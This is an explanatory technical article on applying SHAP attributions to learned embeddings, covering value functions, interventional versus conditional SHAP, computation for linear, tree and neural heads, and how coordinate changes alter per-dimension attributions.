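# SHAP attributions on learned embeddings: what they show about the signals behind a model's output

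## Embeddings, prediction heads and Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. Each input receives a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on one example and its average output. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

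SHAP is simplest to apply to inputs with plain names, such as age or blood pressure. Many models, though, turn each of several sources of information into a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and compute the output from those lists. Analysts who run SHAP on the embeddings get a ranking of the sources, which they often cite as evidence of which source "drives" the model.

### From signals to an output

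*Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case* (Van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with the usual structure to predict death after hip surgery. The data cover 1,669 patients aged 71 or over, 7.8% of whom died within 30 days. The model takes five signals, or named sources of information: 76 items of patient data from before the operation, a hip X-ray, a chest X-ray, vital signs during surgery, and the drugs given during surgery. Each of the first four goes through an encoder, a network that turns raw data into a fixed-length list of numbers, in this case 16. The 17 drug entries go in without encoding. Joining the lists end to end gives a vector of 81 numbers, which a small network with 64 hidden units turns into a probability of death.

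The joined vector is an embedding, a learned vector of numbers that represents one or more signals (although the 17 drug entries in this one are not learned). The small network at the end is the prediction head. Each of the 81 positions is a dimension, and the dimensions that belong to one signal form that signal's block. "Prediction embedding" has no standard definition, so here it means any learned vector that a prediction head takes as input.

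Other models vary this design. HAIM, a medical system described in *Automated Ensemble Multimodal Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024), joins vectors from pre-trained encoders and passes them to its head, XGBoost, which is an ensemble of decision trees. In *LeMoF* (2026), also a clinical model, the final stage receives predictions that earlier models made from different levels of each data source. The split of work between encoder and head varies too. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) argues that the head's complexity affects what information the embedding must carry, because a simple head can absorb little complexity.

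A SHAP analysis that starts at the embedding explains only the prediction head, because the encoders have already computed the embedding by the time the calculation begins.

### Dividing credit among players

A Shapley calculation needs players, coalitions and a value function. The players are the units that receive credit. A coalition is a set of players that count as present while the rest count as absent. The value function v(S) assigns a number to every coalition S, such as the model's output when only the players in S are present.

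The analyst chooses the players, which in the hip-fracture model could be the 81 dimensions, the five blocks, or the original pixels and lab results. The analyst can also mix different kinds of players. For example, *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026), on a detector of precancerous mouth disorders, compares the SHAP values of unnamed features from an image encoder with those of individual yes-or-no questionnaire items.

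The value function is harder to choose, because a head built for 81 numbers cannot run on 30. The analyst must either set the missing 51 to zero or average the head's output over values taken from other examples. Interventional SHAP takes those values regardless of what the present players are, while conditional SHAP takes values in keeping with them. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based work.

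Once the players and v are fixed, the credit of player i among n players is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the difference it makes on joining S. The first is a weight. With three players the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two singly, and 1/3 for joining both.

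*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent form, in which the players enter one at a time and player i's Shapley value is the change in v when i enters, averaged over all possible orders. The weight on S is therefore the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In an invented example, the two players are the patient record and the vital signs. The model predicts a 20% risk of death with neither present, 60% with the record alone, 50% with the vital signs alone, and 70% with both.

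| Order of entry | Change when the record enters | Change when the vital signs enter |
|---|---|---|
| Record, then vital signs | 60 − 20 = 40 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Vital signs, then record | 70 − 50 = 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The record gets 30 points and the vital signs get 20. The two overlap, so each adds less after the other than it does alone, and the average splits the overlap between them.

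This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the difference between the value with all players present and the value with none, here 30 + 20 = 70 − 20. Symmetry requires equal credit for two players who make the same difference to every coalition. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who never changes anything. Additivity requires a player's credit in a sum of games to equal the sum of its credits in those games, so if a head adds up the outputs of many trees, a player's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for the individual trees.

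No other rule satisfies all four. Kumar and colleagues note that this uniqueness depends on having the whole set, since dropping symmetry, dummy or additivity allows other rules. The theorem applies to dividing any v, so it doesn't establish whether v measures anything of interest, or whether 81 dimensions or five blocks are the right players.

### From one prediction to a ranking

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by taking a model's inputs as the players and its expected output, given the inputs in S, as the value function. For an input x with M parts, the model's output f(x) then splits into

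f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

where φ₀, the base value, is the average output when no inputs are known. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values combine it with two further conditions: a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every coalition.

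In the hip-fracture model, f is the head and M is 81. The base value is 36.2%, far above the 7.8% of patients who died, probably because the training procedure weighted the rare deaths more heavily. The credits therefore explain the difference between an output and the model's own average, which need not be close to the real death rate. For one patient, the output was 80.7%. The block for the pre-operative patient data accounts for 46 points of the rise and no other block for more than 3, so the other four must roughly cancel. For another patient, the output was 1.2%, and the same block lowered it by 31 points. These block figures are sums over dimensions; an alternative is to treat each block as a single player, which gives the group Shapley value.

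Ranking signals across a dataset requires one number for each signal. The usual measure is mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a player's SHAP values over all examples, ignoring their signs. If the signs were kept, a player that adds 20 points for half the patients and subtracts 20 for the other half would average zero. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) defines SHAP importance as mean absolute SHAP.

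The average doesn't show how a player's effect is spread across patients. A player that moves the output by 50 points for one patient in a hundred scores the same as one that moves it by half a point for everybody. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modelled mortality in 14,407 people and found that some medical measurements had a low overall score but very large effects on a few individuals. They recommend plotting a dot for every person beside the bar chart.

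Authors often convert the scores into shares of the total. For the hip-fracture model, van de Beld and colleagues report average shares over 25 runs of 70.3% for the pre-operative patient data, 10.4% for vital signs, 7.3% for the chest X-ray, 7.0% for the hip X-ray and 5.0% for drugs. The share for vital signs has a standard deviation of 10.5 points, as large as the share itself, so only the top rank of the patient data is secure. Shares also add up to 100% whether the model predicts well or badly.

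### Output or performance

The attributions so far credit players for moving the output, whether or not they moved it towards the truth. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) describes its own method as "performance-agnostic" for this reason. It studied six systems that recognise speech from sound and lip movements together, and credited the encoders' audio and video features for the probability of each word fragment the system produced, correct or not. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, audio still held 38 to 46% of the credit. The paper interprets this as a persistent bias towards audio. That is a fair reading of what moves the output, but the shares alone cannot show whether the noisy audio helped or harmed recognition.

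Alternatively, v can measure performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define v(S) as the drop in average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) when the model has the inputs in S, compared with giving every example the same average prediction. The Shapley values of this game are called SAGE values. Because the Shapley value is linear, an input's SAGE value is the average of its signed credits on individual examples, so help on some examples offsets harm on others.

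The invented patient shows how much the two can differ. We can use squared error as the loss, with death as 1 and survival as 0, and compute each player's credit for reducing it.

| Player | Credit for the output | Credit for accuracy, if the patient died | Credit for accuracy, if the patient survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | +30 points | +0.32 | −0.28 |
| Vital signs | +20 points | +0.23 | −0.17 |

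The output credits are the same whether or not the patient survived. If the patient survived, both players made the prediction worse, and the record, which has the larger output credit, worsened it more. A signal that made the prediction worse for every patient could therefore rank first by mean absolute SHAP.

To simulate deployment, Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on a year of hospital data to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years. They applied SHAP to the model's loss instead of its output. An input recording atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first, but it became steadily less useful and eventually made the predictions worse, because technology and staffing had changed how long the relevant procedures took. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports a much smaller example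 using Titanic survival data, in which SHAP gave weight to the passenger ID, a number with no bearing on survival. This happened partly because the calculation included passengers from the trees' own training data. The spurious credit disappeared when the calculation used only held-out passengers and multiplied each SHAP value by the true outcome before averaging.

The hip-fracture study allows a similar rough comparison. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; guessing gives 0.5. The model with all five signals and the model with only pre-operative patient data both scored 0.78, while models with only the vital signs or only one of the X-rays scored between 0.49 and 0.50. Yet SHAP assigns almost 30% of the output credit to the four signals other than the patient data. Each test set had perhaps 33 deaths, and the AUC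 had a standard deviation of 0.04, so the study could have missed a small benefit from those four signals, but the AUC results don't suggest a benefit in proportion to that 30%.

Neither value function is always the right one. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define separate games for a single prediction, for how much predictions vary across a dataset, and for the expected loss. Performance games can also have whole signals as players. For example, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) uses test-set accuracy as v and sets the absent image types to zero. Most of the embedding rankings that people quote, however, are about the model's output.

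### Three claims people draw from a ranking

The most modest claim is that the model uses a signal, meaning that the output depends on that signal's part of the embedding. *CureGraph* (2025), a model that predicts diseases of old age from data about city neighbourhoods, ranks its embeddings by mean absolute SHAP and concludes that text has the most impact. SHAP credit for the output is fairly direct evidence about this kind of claim. However, some value functions also credit inputs that the model ignores but that correlate with inputs it uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises this objection against SAGE.

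A different claim is that a signal is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing once all the other signals are present. *LeMoF* comes close to inferring this from SHAP values. Within each data source, it picks the level whose prediction has the largest absolute SHAP value, partly to reduce redundancy between levels. But redundancy depends only on what a signal adds to the coalition of all the others, whereas the Shapley value averages what it adds across all coalitions. If the model instead gave the invented patient 60% with both the record and the vital signs present, the same as with the record alone, the vital signs would add nothing to the record but would still receive 15 points of credit.

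Low SHAP values for individual inputs do not rule out that the signal they carry together is necessary, meaning that the remaining signals cannot make up for its removal. Ehrich, May and Eder (2025), in *Machine-learning—enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data*, built a model that classifies how metal deforms under friction from images and from simulation settings such as pressure and nickel content. Its accuracy on the final state of the metal fell sharply without the settings but hardly at all without the images. Yet the SHAP values of the individual settings showed no clear pattern for most of the final states, and many were close to zero. The paper's explanation is that several combinations of pressure and nickel content lead to the same state, so no single setting shows a consistent trend.

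Whether an input is necessary also depends on whether anyone retrains the model without it. A head that learned to rely on the vital signs may do badly when they are removed, even if a head trained without them does just as well as the original did with them.

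## How SHAP values are computed for an embedding

A SHAP calculation on an embedding compares the head's output on one example with its outputs on mixtures of that example and others. With each dimension as a player, it goes like this:

1. Choose the output. A classifier offers its probability p or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%, so the two scales can give different rankings.
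2. Choose the background data, usually the embeddings of some training or test examples.
3. Pick a coalition S. Copy the explained example's values for the dimensions in S into every background vector and leave the other coordinates alone.
4. Run the head on these mixed vectors and average the outputs. The average is v(S).
5. Repeat for other coalitions and combine the differences with the Shapley formula.

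For an embedding x and m background vectors b, step 4 is

v(S) = (1/m) Σ f(x on S, b elsewhere)

where the sum runs over the background vectors. This is interventional SHAP.

The background determines what a prediction is compared with. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of an older man's predicted risk of death. If the background is the whole population, the credits explain why his risk differs from the average person's. His age will probably get much less credit if the background is other older men, because the credits then explain why his risk differs from theirs.

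### Linear heads

If the head is linear, the calculation reduces to one multiplication per dimension. Write the head as

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

and let μ_d be the mean of dimension d in the background data. Averaging a linear function over the background replaces each absent coordinate by its mean, so

v(S) = b + Σ w_d x_d (over d in S) + Σ w_d μ_d (over d not in S)

When dimension d joins a coalition, its term changes from w_d μ_d to w_d x_d and nothing else moves. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is the average:

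φ_d = w_d (x_d − μ_d)

A dimension with weight 0.5, value 3 and mean 1 has a SHAP value of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A dimension at its mean has a SHAP value of 0, however large its weight. Across a dataset, a dimension's mean absolute SHAP value is its absolute weight times its average distance from its mean, so a dimension with a small weight can rank above one with a large weight if its values are spread widely enough.

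The base value is b + Σ w_d μ_d, because the base value and the credits must add up to the output. Lundberg and Lee give b as the base value, which is correct only if the terms w_d μ_d add up to zero.

Some heads that look more complicated are linear too. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a detector for hallucinations, meaning statements in a language model's answer that the retrieved source texts do not support. A second language model, the observer, reads the sources, the question and the answer. The detector averages the observer's internal activations at one middle layer over the words of the answer, giving a vector h of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer. It then standardises each dimension by subtracting its training mean μ_d and dividing by its standard deviation s_d. Next, it projects the result onto 512 principal components, the directions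 along which the training vectors vary most. Finally, a logistic regression with weights w and intercept b converts the projection into a probability.

Each step before the final probability is linear, so they collapse into one. If W is the matrix whose columns are the principal components and S is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the combined weight vector is

w̃ = S⁻¹ W w

and the log-odds of a hallucination are

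b + Σ w̃_d (h_d − μ_d)

With the training set as background, each term of this sum is already the SHAP value of one dimension, and the base value is b. The projection affects the final formula only by limiting which weight vectors training can reach, with 513 free parameters instead of as many as 5,121. The detector is reasonably accurate, with an AUC between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 test answers across four observers, so the closed form applies to heads that people would want to use.

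The closed form holds for the log-odds but not for the probability, because the effect of one dimension on the probability depends on the values of the others. SHAP values for the probability require one of the methods for nonlinear heads.

### Trees, networks and sampling

For a general head, an exact calculation needs v(S) for every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. The hip-fracture model has 2⁸¹ coalitions (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) if each dimension is a player, but only 32 if each of its five blocks is a player. An embedding with six blocks of 800 dimensions each has 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ coalitions of dimensions and 64 coalitions of blocks. With 100 background vectors per coalition, the block calculation takes at most 6,400 runs of the head.

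TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for tree ensembles without enumerating subsets of dimensions. An example reaches a leaf only by passing the tests on the path to it, so the algorithm divides each leaf's output among the few dimensions on that path, then sums over leaves and trees. The interventional version is exact, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background vectors. The path-dependent version needs no background vectors. Where a tree tests an absent dimension, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. This version takes on the order of LH² steps for a tree with L leaves and depth H.

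Deep SHAP is for neural networks. It compares the network's activations on the explained embedding with those on a background vector and passes the differences back from the output, layer by layer, treating each nonlinear unit as linear between the two. This takes little more computation than running the network once per background vector. The credits add up to the difference between the output for the embedding and the average output for the background vectors. However, they only approximate the Shapley values because the units are not linear, and using more background vectors does not remove this error.

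KernelSHAP and permutation sampling need only the head's outputs, so they work for any head. Permutation sampling averages each dimension's marginal contribution over a random sample of entry orders instead of all of them, switching the dimensions one at a time from background values to the example's own. KernelSHAP draws random coalitions and fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which players are present. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a coalition of size |S| among M players gets the weight

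(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size, the regression coefficients over all coalitions are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of coalitions they are estimates.

These estimates take a lot of computation for a wide embedding. One random order of 4,800 dimensions with 100 background vectors takes about 480,000 runs of the head and gives a single noisy estimate for each dimension. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on models with 10, 79 and 280 inputs. When they added 100 inputs with no effect to the smallest model, the estimates converged more slowly. Methods that concentrate their samples on the inputs whose contributions vary most slowed least, and also did best on the model with 280 inputs. Chen and colleagues warn that sampling error can still change the order of the inputs after a common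 stopping rule has ended the run. So in an embedding with thousands of weak dimensions, the order of all but the top few may be noise unless the analyst has checked convergence.

### What replaces an absent coordinate

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example that shows how much depends on the meaning of "absent". A head reads two dimensions and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two dimensions are always equal, both 0 for half the examples and both 1 for the other half. For an example with both at 1, the credits are:

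| Replacement for an absent dimension | Base value | Credit of dimension 1 | Credit of dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Values from background examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average over values likely given the present dimension | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues work out the last two rows, and the first two follow in the same way.

Zero is the easiest replacement value to program, but it often has no meaning. The 2022 survey describes a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets no credit if the analyst codes male as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the model's prediction for him is the same. The zero point in an embedding can also be arbitrary. Adding a constant to one dimension and correcting the head's intercept leaves every prediction unchanged but changes that dimension's credit against a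 zero baseline.

An all-zero embedding is an especially doubtful baseline. In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) calculate Shapley values for whole types of input, such as text and images, with accuracy as the value function. They replace a single missing type with zeros. They argue that an all-zero input produces one fixed prediction that depends on accidents of training, such as the model's random starting weights, so when every type is missing they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The empty coalition has weight 1/n in each of the n players' Shapley values, so with two players, half of any error in v(∅) goes into each score. Their argument also casts some doubt on using zeros for a single missing block, unless the head was trained on inputs with such blocks.

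Using the mean vector as the baseline avoids the arbitrary choice of zero, and for a linear head it gives exactly the same SHAP values as the interventional method. For a nonlinear head, the results can differ. Suppose a dimension takes only the values −1 and +1, equally often, and the head outputs its square. The output is 1 for every example, so averaging over background examples gives the dimension a SHAP value of 0. The mean is 0, a value that no example has, and using it as the baseline gives the dimension a SHAP value of 1.

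Using a sample of background vectors avoids this because it averages outputs instead of inputs. The conditional average is much harder to estimate. Hardly any two examples will share even a handful of embedding coordinates, so an analyst will rarely find examples that match the present ones. The survey illustrates the problem with height, since few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall. The alternatives are to assume that the embeddings follow a normal distribution, to train a generative model that fills in the missing coordinates, or to train a surrogate that predicts the head's output from incomplete vectors. Chen and colleagues prefer the last two, but point out that the results are hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown outside simple artificial cases.

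### Vectors the encoder never produces

Copying some coordinates into another example's vector can create combinations that do not occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the calculation may combine "never married" with "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a case where a third input is always the product of the first two. Almost any replacement for the third input breaks this relationship, so the model is evaluated on a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

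Mixing coordinates from different embeddings often gives a vector the encoder can't produce, because the encoder computes all the coordinates from the same input. Some encoders, for example, scale every vector to length 1. If two examples have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping one coordinate gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), which such an encoder can't produce because their lengths are about 1.41 and 0. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. If d hidden factors determine n coordinates, the real vectors lie on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and satisfy n − d constraints that mixed vectors usually break. Two heads can agree everywhere on this surface but differ off it, so interventional SHAP can give different explanations for the same predictions.

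Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that uses this weakness. The attacker builds a model that discriminates when its input is data from real people, but not when its input is one of the odd mixtures of feature values that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

For a linear head, the mixtures cause no problem because the formula uses only the weights and the means. The same ambiguity appears in the weights instead, because when dimensions are strongly correlated, quite different weights can predict equally well but give different SHAP values. Penalizing large weights, or using a projection like the one in the hallucination detector, reduces this ambiguity.

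### The dispute between interventional and conditional SHAP

The conditional and interventional versions agree when the dimensions are statistically independent, which the dimensions of an embedding rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with the interventional average instead.

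Their argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, an experimenter sets it to a value and lets the others vary as they normally do. Observing that value instead also gives information about the other inputs, so the result includes their effects too. This is why conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a dimension that the head ignores in the table above. The argument suits embeddings well because an analyst can overwrite a coordinate and run the head again.

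In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested both versions on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their means. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because setting an input to its mean in a linear model removes exactly its interventional SHAP value. The test therefore confirms that interventional SHAP describes the model's arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants would find the explanation more useful.

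Frye and colleagues argue for conditional SHAP using an artificial dataset in which the correct explanation is known. Each of its 10,000 points has 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features lie near the same number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features lie near the opposite number from the rest. A tree-based detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. It failed because it mixes features from different points, and mixing a normal point near 0 with one near 1 produces an artificial outlier. Conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes, but Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which is not known for any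 real embedding.

In another experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The interventional SHAP value of sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. The interventional value is accurate in the sense that the new network ignores the sex input, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the network now treats men and women alike.

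Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model doesn't receive. The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a linear model of mortality, fitted to 25,535 people, that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When the analysts added body mass index to the features being scored, it got credit because it correlates with the model's inputs, and those inputs got less.

Frye and colleagues show that in conditional SHAP, if the model's probabilities approach the true ones, v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given only the inputs in S. The SHAP values then describe how informative the inputs are, regardless of which ones the model uses. To check this, they predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no facts about other drugs and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those facts. The Shapley values of the forests' accuracies agreed with the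 conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten facts. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is supposed to approximate conditional SHAP, gave values closer to the interventional ones.

Chen and colleagues describe interventional SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. To illustrate the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends choosing between the two methods on the same basis. But Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional SHAP for risk management, because the interventional version can give implausibly large credits to highly correlated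 inputs. Kumar and colleagues call the choice "a catch-22".

Interventional SHAP is better suited to testing a claim that a head uses a certain block, provided that the result does not depend on the head's behaviour on unrealistic vectors. However, it cannot show which sources carry information about the outcome. Conditional SHAP can, but it cannot show which of two matching blocks a head uses, because it gives identical credits to any two heads that agree on real data.

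Authors do not always know whether they have computed conditional or interventional SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues compare each algorithm's stated definition with what it computes, and they list KernelSHAP as having a conditional definition but computing interventional values. Authors who quote Lundberg and Lee's definition and then run KernelSHAP have therefore reported interventional values.

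### SHAP on 200 dimensions of Hindi word vectors

In *The power of context*, Bakowski (2026) applied SHAP directly to the dimensions of an embedding. Hindi has many pairs of near-synonyms in which one word comes from Sanskrit and the other from Persian or Arabic. Bakowski chose 135 such pairs and represented each word by a vector of 200 numbers from Word2Vec, which learns a word's vector from the words around it in a corpus. The corpus contained about 768 million words and punctuation marks. Bakowski then trained a random forest to predict a word's origin from its vector. Over 100,000 random splits into training and test words, it was right about 88% of the time.

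No dimension stood out in the SHAP analysis. Even the most important one had values only between −0.10 and +0.06. Bakowski concludes that the predictive power is spread fairly evenly across the embedding, but notes that some dimensions are strongly associated with word origin.

The range is larger than it looks if the forest's output was a probability. In that case, the base value should be near 0.5, because the two origins are equally common. The credits for a word can then add up to about 0.5 at most in either direction, and 0.10 is a fifth of that. Bakowski does not state the output scale, the background data or the version of SHAP, so the numbers are hard to compare with those from other studies.

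A further experiment in the same study better supports the conclusion. Bakowski trained new forests on only the first n dimensions, for every n from 1 to 200. Accuracy passed 80% at about 50 dimensions and rose slowly after that, and random selections of dimensions showed a similar pattern. Since many different sets of 50 dimensions work nearly as well as all 200, the information about origin cannot be confined to a few coordinates. It could still lie along a single direction that combines many coordinates. For example, the hallucination detector uses only one direction, its weight vector w̃, and SHAP divides the attribution for it among thousands of dimensions.

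## Why a single embedding dimension has no fixed meaning

The coordinates of an embedding are partly an accident of training. An analyst can rewrite the embedding in other coordinates and adjust the head to match, and the model will still give the same output for every input. But the SHAP values of the individual dimensions will usually change, sometimes so much that a dimension that had no credit gets all of it.

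### One model in several coordinate systems

Take a linear head f(x) = b + wᵀx, where wᵀx is the sum of each weight times its coordinate. Choose any invertible matrix A, multiply every embedding by it, and multiply the weights by its inverse transpose:

x′ = Ax and w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same:

w′ᵀx′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = wᵀx

The background mean becomes Aμ, and the closed form for linear heads gives new dimension d a SHAP value of w′_d (x′_d − μ′_d). The new values have the same total as the old ones, but the old values do not otherwise constrain them.

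Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and an example differs from the mean by (1, −0.5). Every row below describes the same model and example.

| Coordinates | Weights | Deviation from mean | SHAP values | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | (1, −0.5) | 3, −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rotated so that one axis follows the weights | (5, 0) | (0.2, −1.1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated to maximise the absolute sum | (3.84, 3.20) | (0.86, −0.72) | 3.30, −2.30 | 1 | 5.59 |
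| Sheared, k = 2 | (3, −2) | (0, −0.5) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sheared, k = 10 | (3, −26) | (−4, −0.5) | −12, 13 | 1 | 25 |

A rotation keeps the lengths of both vectors, 5 for the weights and about 1.118 for the deviation, so the absolute SHAP values can't sum to more than the product of the two lengths, about 5.59. A shear that adds k times the second coordinate to the first has no such limit. The SHAP values become 3 − 1.5k and −2 + 1.5k, and the sum of their absolute values grows without bound as k increases.

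For any linear head, some rotation of the embedding puts the whole weight vector on the first axis, so the first dimension gets all the credit for every example. Another rotation gives it none. A finding that a linear head's credit is concentrated in a few dimensions, or spread over hundreds, therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the head. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, an essay on interpreting neural networks, similarly argues that finding sparsity is uninformative if every coordinate system is allowed, because some system always makes a layer sparse.

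The argument extends to nonlinear heads, because the new head f′(x′) = f(A⁻¹x′) recovers the original embedding and then applies f. A neural-network head usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can absorb A⁻¹. If the encoder also ends in a linear layer, that layer can absorb A, and the rewritten model has the same architecture as the original.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tried such changes on trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same and no raw output moved by more than about 0.000015. Yet the cosine similarity between two images' hidden vectors (a measure of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. Only about eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same, an average overlap of 0.72 when shared neighbours are counted as a fraction of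 all those on either list. A network that classifies photographs gave a similar overlap, although its cosine similarities changed by only 0.05. Cain measured similarities, not SHAP values, but both depend on the coordinates.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) tests whether a statistic depends on the coordinates by changing them while keeping the model's inputs and outputs fixed. Any change in the statistic must then come from the coordinates. For SHAP, an analyst can rotate the embedding at random, adjust the head to compensate, and recompute the ranking. The paper also criticises reference data made by shuffling each coordinate separately, because the distribution of a single coordinate depends on the chosen basis, or set of axes. Interventional SHAP on single dimensions has a similar weakness, since it also replaces coordinates one at a time.

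### What does not depend on the coordinates

Changing the units of a dimension does not change its SHAP value, because if every value is ten times larger, the dimension's weight is ten times smaller. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) formally requires this under the name affine scale invariance. A temperature, for example, should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. For Shapley values that divide up the variance of an output, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves the stronger result that any invertible transformation of each variable by itself leaves them unchanged.

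Changing a variable's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its SHAP value, but it does change its raw gradient. A linear head's gradient, for example, is its weights, which depend on the units of its inputs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, for models built from products of factors, rescaling the factors can produce any ranking of the components by raw gradient without changing any prediction. SHAP values can still change when a new coordinate mixes old ones, as x₁ + 10x₂ does.

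Under a linear head, each block of the embedding keeps its signed sum of SHAP values as long as the mixing stays within blocks. Suppose the embedding consists of a block x_P for the patient record and a block x_V for the vital signs, and the analyst transforms them separately, to A_P x_P and A_V x_V. The signed sum over the record's dimensions is still w_Pᵀ(x_P − μ_P), because the matrices cancel just as they did for the whole embedding.

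Unlike the signed sum, the sum of absolute values can change when the coordinates are rotated. If the two dimensions in the table form the record's block, and the vital signs have one dimension with a SHAP value of 2, the sums of absolute values in the original coordinates are 5 for the record and 2 for the vital signs. After the rotation that gives the record SHAP values of 1 and 0, its sum falls to 1, below that of the vital signs. The signed sums are 1 for the record and 2 for the vital signs in both cases.

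For a nonlinear head, rotating a block can change even the signed sum of its attributions. Suppose the head outputs x₁x₂y, where x₁ and x₂ form the record's block and y is the vital signs, and SHAP explains the example (1, 1, 1) against a single background vector of zeros. The output is 1 only if all three dimensions have their example values, so each gets 1/3 and the record's block gets 2/3. If the record's block is rotated by 45 degrees, one new axis points along (1, 1). The other new coordinate is 0 in both the example and the background, so it gets no credit. The remaining record coordinate and y share the credit equally, so the record's block gets 1/2.

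The group Shapley value, which treats each block as a single player, is 1/2 in both coordinate systems. It doesn't depend on the coordinates for any head, because replacing the whole block A_P x_P with A_P b_P, where b is a background vector, has the same effect on the output as replacing x_P with b_P. The conditional version doesn't depend on them either, since knowing A_P x_P is the same as knowing x_P. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) applies this reasoning to a single feature, whose information and Shapley value stay the same when it is re-encoded smoothly and reversibly.

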